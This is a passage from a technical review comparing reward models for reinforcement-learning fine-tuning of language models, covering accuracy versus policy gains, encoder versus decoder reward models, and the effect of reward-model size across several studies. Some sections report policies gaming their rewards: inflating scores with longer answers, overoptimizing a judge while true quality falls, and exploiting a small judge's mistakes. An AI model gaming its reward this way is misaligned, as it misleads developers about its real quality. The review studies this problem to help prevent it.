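Part of this plateau may come from how Malik and colleagues compared the policies. They report the best checkpoint from runs with various settings, which reduces the differences between reward models. The nine benchmarks may also miss improvements in tone or helpfulness that people would notice. The plateau therefore applies to this policy and these benchmarks, and a harder test might show differences between the reward models.

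The most accurate reward model of the 17, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also had the best best-of-16 score. But after PPO, its policy averaged 54.5, barely above the starting score, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results, so accuracy predicts how well a reward model selects answers much better than it predicts how well the model trains a policy.

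Generative judges can show the same reversal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that wrote out their reasoning did better on static tests, but judges that gave only a verdict trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the eighth, the difference was well within the margin of error. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the cause may be how the judges were trained rather than whether they wrote out their reasoning.

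### Encoders and base-model mismatch

Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were much less useful for training Tulu 3 8B SFT than reward models built from Tulu itself. The two models come from the same pretrained network and use the same tokenizer, and differ only in their later training. This looks like a bad sign for encoder reward models, because an encoder also differs from the policy in its pretraining task, text, size and tokenizer.

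But the experiment didn't include encoders. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. They also don't establish why the mismatch hurts. In a separate analysis, they found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards answers that resemble Llama's instead of better ones. An encoder that doesn't generate text has no answers of its own to favour, although it could learn to favour answers from the models that wrote its training pairs.

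A policy can still improve when its reward model is built from a different model. PairRM improved a Mistral policy, and a RoBERTa reward model made Qwen policies safer in Li and colleagues' experiments. In Razin and colleagues' runs, Pythia policies improved with reward models built from Llama and Gemma. For each of the four Llama policies, the best Llama-based reward model produced a larger gain than GRM-Gemma-2-2B, but the difference was only 0.003 to 0.040, and the Llama-based models had more parameters. None of these experiments compared an encoder with a reward model built from the policy itself, so how much the mismatch reduces a policy's gains from an encoder is unknown.

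The developer can reduce the mismatch in the data even though the networks will always differ. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs of the policy's own answers doubled the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.630. An even mixture still raised it to 0.555 and lost almost no accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. The gain may be smaller for an encoder, because the reward models in that experiment started from the policy's own network. The preference data should also contain prompts like those in the reinforcement-learning run, because reward models trained only on Skywork's data did worse with Tulu's prompts.

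### What to measure besides accuracy

The most useful tests of a reward model use answers from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 training prompts, and a sample that size is also reasonable for testing an encoder. If a prompt and its answer average 500 tokens together, DeBERTa-v3-large can score all 5,000 answers in about eight seconds on a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second, which is much less time than it takes to generate them.

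To measure the score spread, the developer computes the variance of the ten scores for each prompt, averages these variances over the prompts, and divides by the variance of all 5,000 scores. A low ratio may only mean that the encoder's average score differs from prompt to prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss allows these differences, and GRPO removes them. A spread within each prompt that is mostly noise would be more worrying.

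To check how much of the spread in scores depends on the random seed, a developer can train a second encoder with a different seed, subtract each prompt's average from each encoder's scores, and correlate the results. A correlation of 0.8 means the two encoders share most of the spread, while 0.3 means most of it depends on the seed and GRPO will train the policy largely on noise. A high correlation doesn't prove that the scores are right, since both encoders may favour longer answers.

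Counting the prompts on which the encoder gives a usable signal also helps. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) counts the prompts whose answers don't all receive the same reward, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. An encoder's scores are rarely exactly equal, so the developer should count only groups whose score spread clearly exceeds the difference between the two encoders.

A strong judge can then label one pair of answers per prompt. The share of pairs on which the encoder's ranking matches the judge's label is its preference accuracy on the policy's own answers. With 500 pairs and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about four points. The judge can also compare the answer the encoder scores highest among the ten with one chosen at random. If the highest-scored answers don't win clearly more than half of these comparisons, the encoder is not ready for reinforcement learning.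 A good result is less conclusive, because in Malik and colleagues' experiment the reward model with the highest best-of-16 score trained one of the worst policies.

The final test is a short trial run with the two or three best candidates, using the same algorithm, prompts and KL penalty as the planned run. For GRPO, a second trial without dividing by the standard deviation is also useful. A separate judge should compare the policies at several checkpoints and at similar KL divergences. The reward model that leads after 50 steps may not be the best choice, since a large spread in rewards can produce fast early gains that later level off or reverse, so the trial should continue until the judge's ratings stop rising for at least one candidate.

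## What a larger reward model adds to the trained policy

A trial run can show which of two or three reward models trains the better policy, but few developers can afford to include a 70-billion-parameter model just to test the effect of size. Several teams have published comparisons that train the same policy against reward models of different sizes. The benefit of a larger reward model ranges from almost nothing to a clear improvement with each increase in size, depending on the task, the training and the measure of quality.

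### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, once on UltraFeedback and once on a larger mixture of preference data. They used each reward model to choose among answers from Tulu 2 13B, a chat model built from Llama 2, in best-of-16 sampling, and to train the same chat model as a policy with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.8 and scored 46.0 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

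| Reward model | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixed data | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixed data | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model nearly doubled the best-of-16 gain but raised the average after PPO by only 0.6 points. This is partly because the two measures cover different benchmarks. Best-of-16 used only benchmarks that require a written answer, while the PPO average also includes multiple-choice questions about facts, on which no preference dataset changed the score much.

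Ivison and colleagues attribute the improvement after PPO mainly to GSM8K. But every GSM8K score in their tables is a multiple of 0.5, so the test probably had 200 problems, and the five-point rise is ten more correct answers. If the two runs' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is also about 5 points. With the mixed data, the gain in mathematics almost disappears, but AlpacaEval 2 rises by 5.9 points, which is more than sampling error on its 805 prompts would usually explain.

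When the UltraFeedback comparison was repeated with a policy built from Llama 3 8B, going from an 8B to a 70B reward model raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8. Reasoning improved from 57.0 to 60.8 and truthfulness from 69.6 to 72.8, while factuality and coding each fell by about a point.

Replacing the 13B reward model with the 70B one increases the compute for PPO on a 13B policy by about 44%, by the usual operation count and assuming a value model as large as the policy. Ivison and colleagues recommend the 70B model but add that the 13B one does almost as well when compute is limited.

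The larger reward models had a clearer advantage when the policy trained on GSM8K's training prompts. Both 70B models then produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13B model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. A developer whose training prompts differ from the preference data may therefore benefit more from a larger reward model than the averages suggest.

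### Reasoning and general chat

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. They trained both on the same data, about 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. The chat data consisted of preference pairs, while the mathematics and code data recorded whether each answer was right. The policy was a fine-tuned GLM4-9B.

The table gives the policy's average on four reasoning benchmarks (MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K) and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The average was 50.7 before training.

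| Training method | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 |

The larger reward model did better in all four set-ups, though its advantage halved when the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt instead of four. Sampling more answers makes up for some of the smaller model's weakness but uses a lot of compute. With GRPO, using 16 answers and the 9B reward model takes nearly three times as many operations as using four answers and the 32B one, and the resulting policy scores half a point lower.

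As in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO produced much smaller gains than best-of-n with the same reward models. Hou and colleagues conclude that inaccurate rewards or the optimization methods may be limiting the policy's gains.

The result was the opposite on AlignBench, a test of alignment in Chinese, where the policy trained with the 9B reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues excluded the test's mathematics and Chinese-reasoning questions so that it would measure general preferences. They suggest that the larger reward model overfits noise in the preference data. The right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code should contain less of that noise, which could explain why size helped with reasoning but not with chat.

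With the reward model fixed at 32B, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 points for a 200B policy. A stronger policy probably makes fewer mistakes that a 32B reward model can detect.

### Longer answers and unstable training

Small reward models can also fail because the policy exploits them. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an NVIDIA report on training reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each on 82,000 preference pairs. RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 for the smallest model to 95.2 for the largest.

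The NVIDIA team used these reward models with GRPO to train a 7B policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B. The 72B reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests. Its lead was clearest with style control, which corrects for the judge's preference for length and formatting. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about 3 points higher than the one trained with the 7B reward model, a difference of about one problem out of 30. Differences on code stayed within 1 point.

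The policy trained with the 7B reward model increased its reward mostly by writing longer answers, and it lost much of its ArenaHard score when style control was applied. Answer length stayed much steadier with the 72B reward model.

The difference in length may also explain the mathematics result. The training prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming, so the reward models never scored a solution to a competition problem. Wang and colleagues think preference training helps reasoning by making answers less repetitive and less wordy. A reward model that encourages longer answers would cancel some of that benefit.

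Early runs with the 7B reward model tended to collapse. Three techniques delayed this, including a KL penalty, which the main recipe leaves out, and averaging the loss within each answer before averaging over answers. Averaging over all tokens at once gives a 900-token answer nine times the weight of a 100-token one, so a bias towards long answers does more damage.

The remaining technique limits extreme rewards by passing each normalized score through the tanh function:

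$$\tilde r_i=\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the four replies to the panicking speaker, this changes the advantages from 1.47, 0.18, −0.37 and −1.29 to 0.90, 0.18, −0.35 and −0.86. The middle values hardly change, but the extreme ones shrink, so no single score can dominate the update.

| Techniques with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control |
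|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| KL penalty, averaging within answers, tanh | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Averaging within answers improved the ArenaHard score both with and without style control. Adding tanh allowed a much longer run, but the style-controlled score fell slightly, so the additional ArenaHard gain came from style. With the 72B reward model and a different 8B policy, the techniques didn't help, as the style-controlled score was 89.1 with them and 89.4 without. A developer using an encoder should probably expect to need them, since an encoder is far smaller than the 7B reward model that needed them.

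### Judges larger than the policy

The largest gains from reward model size come from an experiment on fiction. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Each judge then picked the preferred and rejected samples used to train a 4B policy with online DPO.

A gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters supplied the judges' training labels. It had learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The same evaluator compared the stories that the trained policies wrote. Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which give the probability that policy A beats policy B as

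$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table lists the six highest-rated combinations, each with the average of its five best ratings during training.

| Judge | Verdict | Policy | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | answer only | 8B | 1645 |
| 14B | answer only | 4B | 1630 |
| 8B | answer only | 4B | 1513 |
| 8B | after reasoning | 4B | 1488 |
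| 4B | answer only | 4B | 1467 |
| 14B | after reasoning | 4B | 1437 |

With judges that give only a verdict, the trained policy keeps improving as the judge grows well beyond the policy's own size. The policy trained with the 14B judge leads the one trained with the 4B judge by 163 points, so it should win about 72% of comparisons between them. Judges that reason before giving a verdict also improved with size, but the 14B one did slightly worse than the 8B one.

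A straight-line fit to all the results, with sizes on a logarithmic scale, gives a gain of 136 Elo points for each doubling in the size of an answer-only judge and 116 for a reasoning judge. Between 4B and 14B, the answer-only ratings rise by only about 90 points per doubling, so the gains were probably steeper among the smaller judges. Doubling the size of the policy added more, 176 points with answer-only judges.

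The reasoning judges were more accurate but usually trained worse policies. With the 4B policy, answer-only judges produced higher peak ratings at every judge size. Their lead ranged from 41 points for the 0.6B and 8B judges, which is within the margin of error, to 269 for the 14B judges. Overoptimization explains some of this difference. In a separate comparison with 4B judges, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the judge's rating of it kept rising. Across the eight matched comparisons, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

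The ratings may not reflect better writing. In the run with a 4B answer-only judge and a 4B policy, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold evaluator also belongs to the same model family as the judges and supplied their labels, so a larger judge might just reproduce its preferences more closely.

Raychev and colleagues also tried a different evaluator, Qwen3-235B, which preferred the policy trained by an answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, an inconclusive result. That test compared the two kinds of verdict, not judge sizes, so the only evidence that size helps comes from the gold evaluator. The experiment also covers only creative writing, with one training run per setting.

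### Program tests and information retrieval

Running a program is a more objective test than asking a judge model. Zhu and colleagues used their three CodeScaler reward models with GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 24,000 programming problems, then measured the share of problems it solved on four benchmarks. Before training, it averaged 24.96% across the four.

| CodeScaler reward model | Policy's average | Gain over the starting policy | Added per doubling of size |
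|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 35.40 | 10.44 | |
| 4B | 37.20 | 12.24 | 1.5 |
| 8B | 38.56 | 13.60 | 1.4 |

The gain from each doubling of reward model size is nearly constant up to 8B, although three runs can't establish a trend. The smallest reward model provides 77% of the largest one's improvement. Training with the 4B reward model worked about as well as training with rewards from running the programs on test cases, which produced an average of 37.01.

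*RANGER* (2026) reports that the benefit of a larger reward model levels off. It trains an agent to search a graph for relevant information, with rewards from a generative judge. Replacing a 24B judge with an 8B one made the results worse than the baseline method's, while replacing it with a 128B one improved them only marginally. The 8B judge gave the most generous scores and the 128B judge the strictest. *RANGER* suggests that the small judge's mistakes may have inflated its scores and given the agent weaknesses to exploit. The three judges come from different Mistral model lines, so they differ in more than size.

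### Why the results differ

| Study | Reward-model sizes | Policy and method | Where gains continued | Where gains were small or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B, 70B | 13B, PPO | GSM8K or AlpacaEval 2, depending on the data | overall average, coding, factuality |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B, 32B | 9B, PPO and GRPO | mathematics and science | MMLU; AlignBench favoured 9B |
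| Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA | 7B to 72B | 7B, GRPO | ArenaHard, AIME 2025 | code |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 14B | 4B, online DPO | stories, with answer-only judges | stories, with reasoning judges above 8B |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.7B to 8B | 8B, GRPO | code, at every step | none in this range |
| *RANGER* | 8B, 24B, 128B | search agent, reinforcement learning | up to 24B | from 24B to 128B |

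Much of the disagreement between studies depends on whether the final test measures the same thing as the preference labels. Gains were steadiest in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where program tests supplied both the labels and the final scores, and in Raychev and colleagues', where one gold evaluator supplied both. Hou and colleagues' reward models were trained on labels that marked answers right or wrong, and they helped most on questions with right answers. The NVIDIA reward models were trained on general preferences, and size helped on ArenaHard but hardly at all on code. If the labels are only weakly related to what the test measures, a larger reward model only gets better at predicting the labels.

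The choice of metric exaggerates the contrast. Elo ratings have no upper limit, and a slight but consistent preference produces a large lead. Averaging over many benchmarks makes gains look smaller. In Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, the larger reward model improved reasoning by 1.9 points and instruction following by 1.4, but the average gain over six categories was 0.6.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model mainly delays the decline in true quality, so its benefit depends on the length of training and the strength of the KL penalty. A short or tightly restricted run may end before a small reward model's weaknesses show. Ivison and colleagues used a KL penalty, and their 70B reward model was more robust than the 13B one when the penalty was low. The NVIDIA runs with a 7B reward model, by contrast, went on long enough to collapse. Choosing the best checkpoint from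 each run also narrows the gap between large and small reward models, as it probably did in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment.

The effect of policy strength is less clear. Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less, but Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges rated larger policies higher. These findings are compatible because the first concerns improvement from the starting point and the second concerns the final level, so a large policy can start high, improve little and still finish ahead.

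In three of the studies, policies trained with larger reward models improved more at mathematics, even though the Skywork models' accuracy on mathematics pairs grew slowly with size. These gains probably have different causes. The gain in Ivison and colleagues' study may be partly chance, Hou and colleagues trained their reward models on correct and incorrect solutions, and the gain in the NVIDIA study may come from shorter answers. None of the studies shows that a larger reward model trained on ordinary preferences is much better at checking a proof.

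### Training data and pretraining against size

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training the reward model on the right kind of pairs also mattered more than a nearly fivefold difference in size. The general-purpose 8B Skywork reward model produced a policy that averaged 29.33 on code, about 6 points below the one trained with the 1.7B CodeScaler. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the CodeScaler runs also rejected programs with syntax errors and kept the rewards for valid programs above zero. With the same safeguards, the Skywork policy's average rose to about 32.0, still 3.4 points behind.

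Different pretraining can have a similar effect. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a family of reward models that learn to distinguish between policies before they are trained on preference labels. In PPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 7B POLAR model raised the policy's average over 20 benchmarks by 9.0%. That policy scored 6.7% higher than one trained with a 72B WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, so the WorldPM model improved the starting policy by only about 2% despite being ten times as large. The two reward models also differ in their preference data, so the result doesn't show how much of POLAR's lead comes from pretraining.

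### Encoders below one billion parameters

Nearly all the reward models in these experiments are larger than any DeBERTa or ModernBERT. The smallest, Raychev and colleagues' 0.6B judge, is a generative decoder, and Gao and colleagues' smaller reward models were decoders too. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether to replace an 8B reward model with a 70B one than on whether to replace an encoder with an 8B model.

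A direct test would fine-tune two reward models on the same preference pairs, an encoder with under 1 billion parameters and a decoder with at least 7 billion, and then train the same starting policy against each. There seems to be no published experiment like this, though a paper on another subject may include one.

The closest comparison is the GRPO experiment in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, which uses two models as reward models, the 150-million-parameter ModernBERT called PrefBERT and GRM-Llama-3B, a decoder 20 times its size. The experiment trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions and follow instructions. GPT-4 rated their answers from 1 to 5.

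| Policy | Before training | With PrefBERT, 0.15B | With GRM-Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.21 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.59 | 3.98 | 3.99 |

The encoder matched the decoder almost exactly. With the 3B policy, the decoder did better on Reddit questions (4.29 against 4.09), and the encoder did better on the other two prompt sets. Human evaluators found the answers from the decoder's policies wordy, which may have inflated GPT-4's ratings.

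But PrefBERT compares each answer with a reference answer, while GRM-Llama judges the answer without one. PrefBERT was also trained on 19,000 rated answers, and GRM-Llama on 80,000 preference pairs. The result is encouraging for a developer who has reference answers for the training prompts. It doesn't show that an encoder could match the decoder without them, and the decoder has only 3B parameters, well short of 7B.

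*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares an encoder with a 7B decoder on the same feedback. It replaces a reward model built from Alpaca-7B with RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, and uses it to choose the best of 64 answers. The purpose was to check a finding that evaluation by humans or AI favours the reward model trained on the same type of feedback, whether ratings or rankings. The finding held with the encoder too. Because best-of-64 doesn't change the policy, the experiment can't show how well either reward model would work in PPO or GRPO.

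The missing experiment could use existing methods. A team could fine-tune ModernBERT-large and an 8B decoder on the same preference pairs, then train a policy against each with GRPO, using two or three random seeds. A separate judge could then compare the resulting policies at several checkpoints. With 800 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.8 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%.
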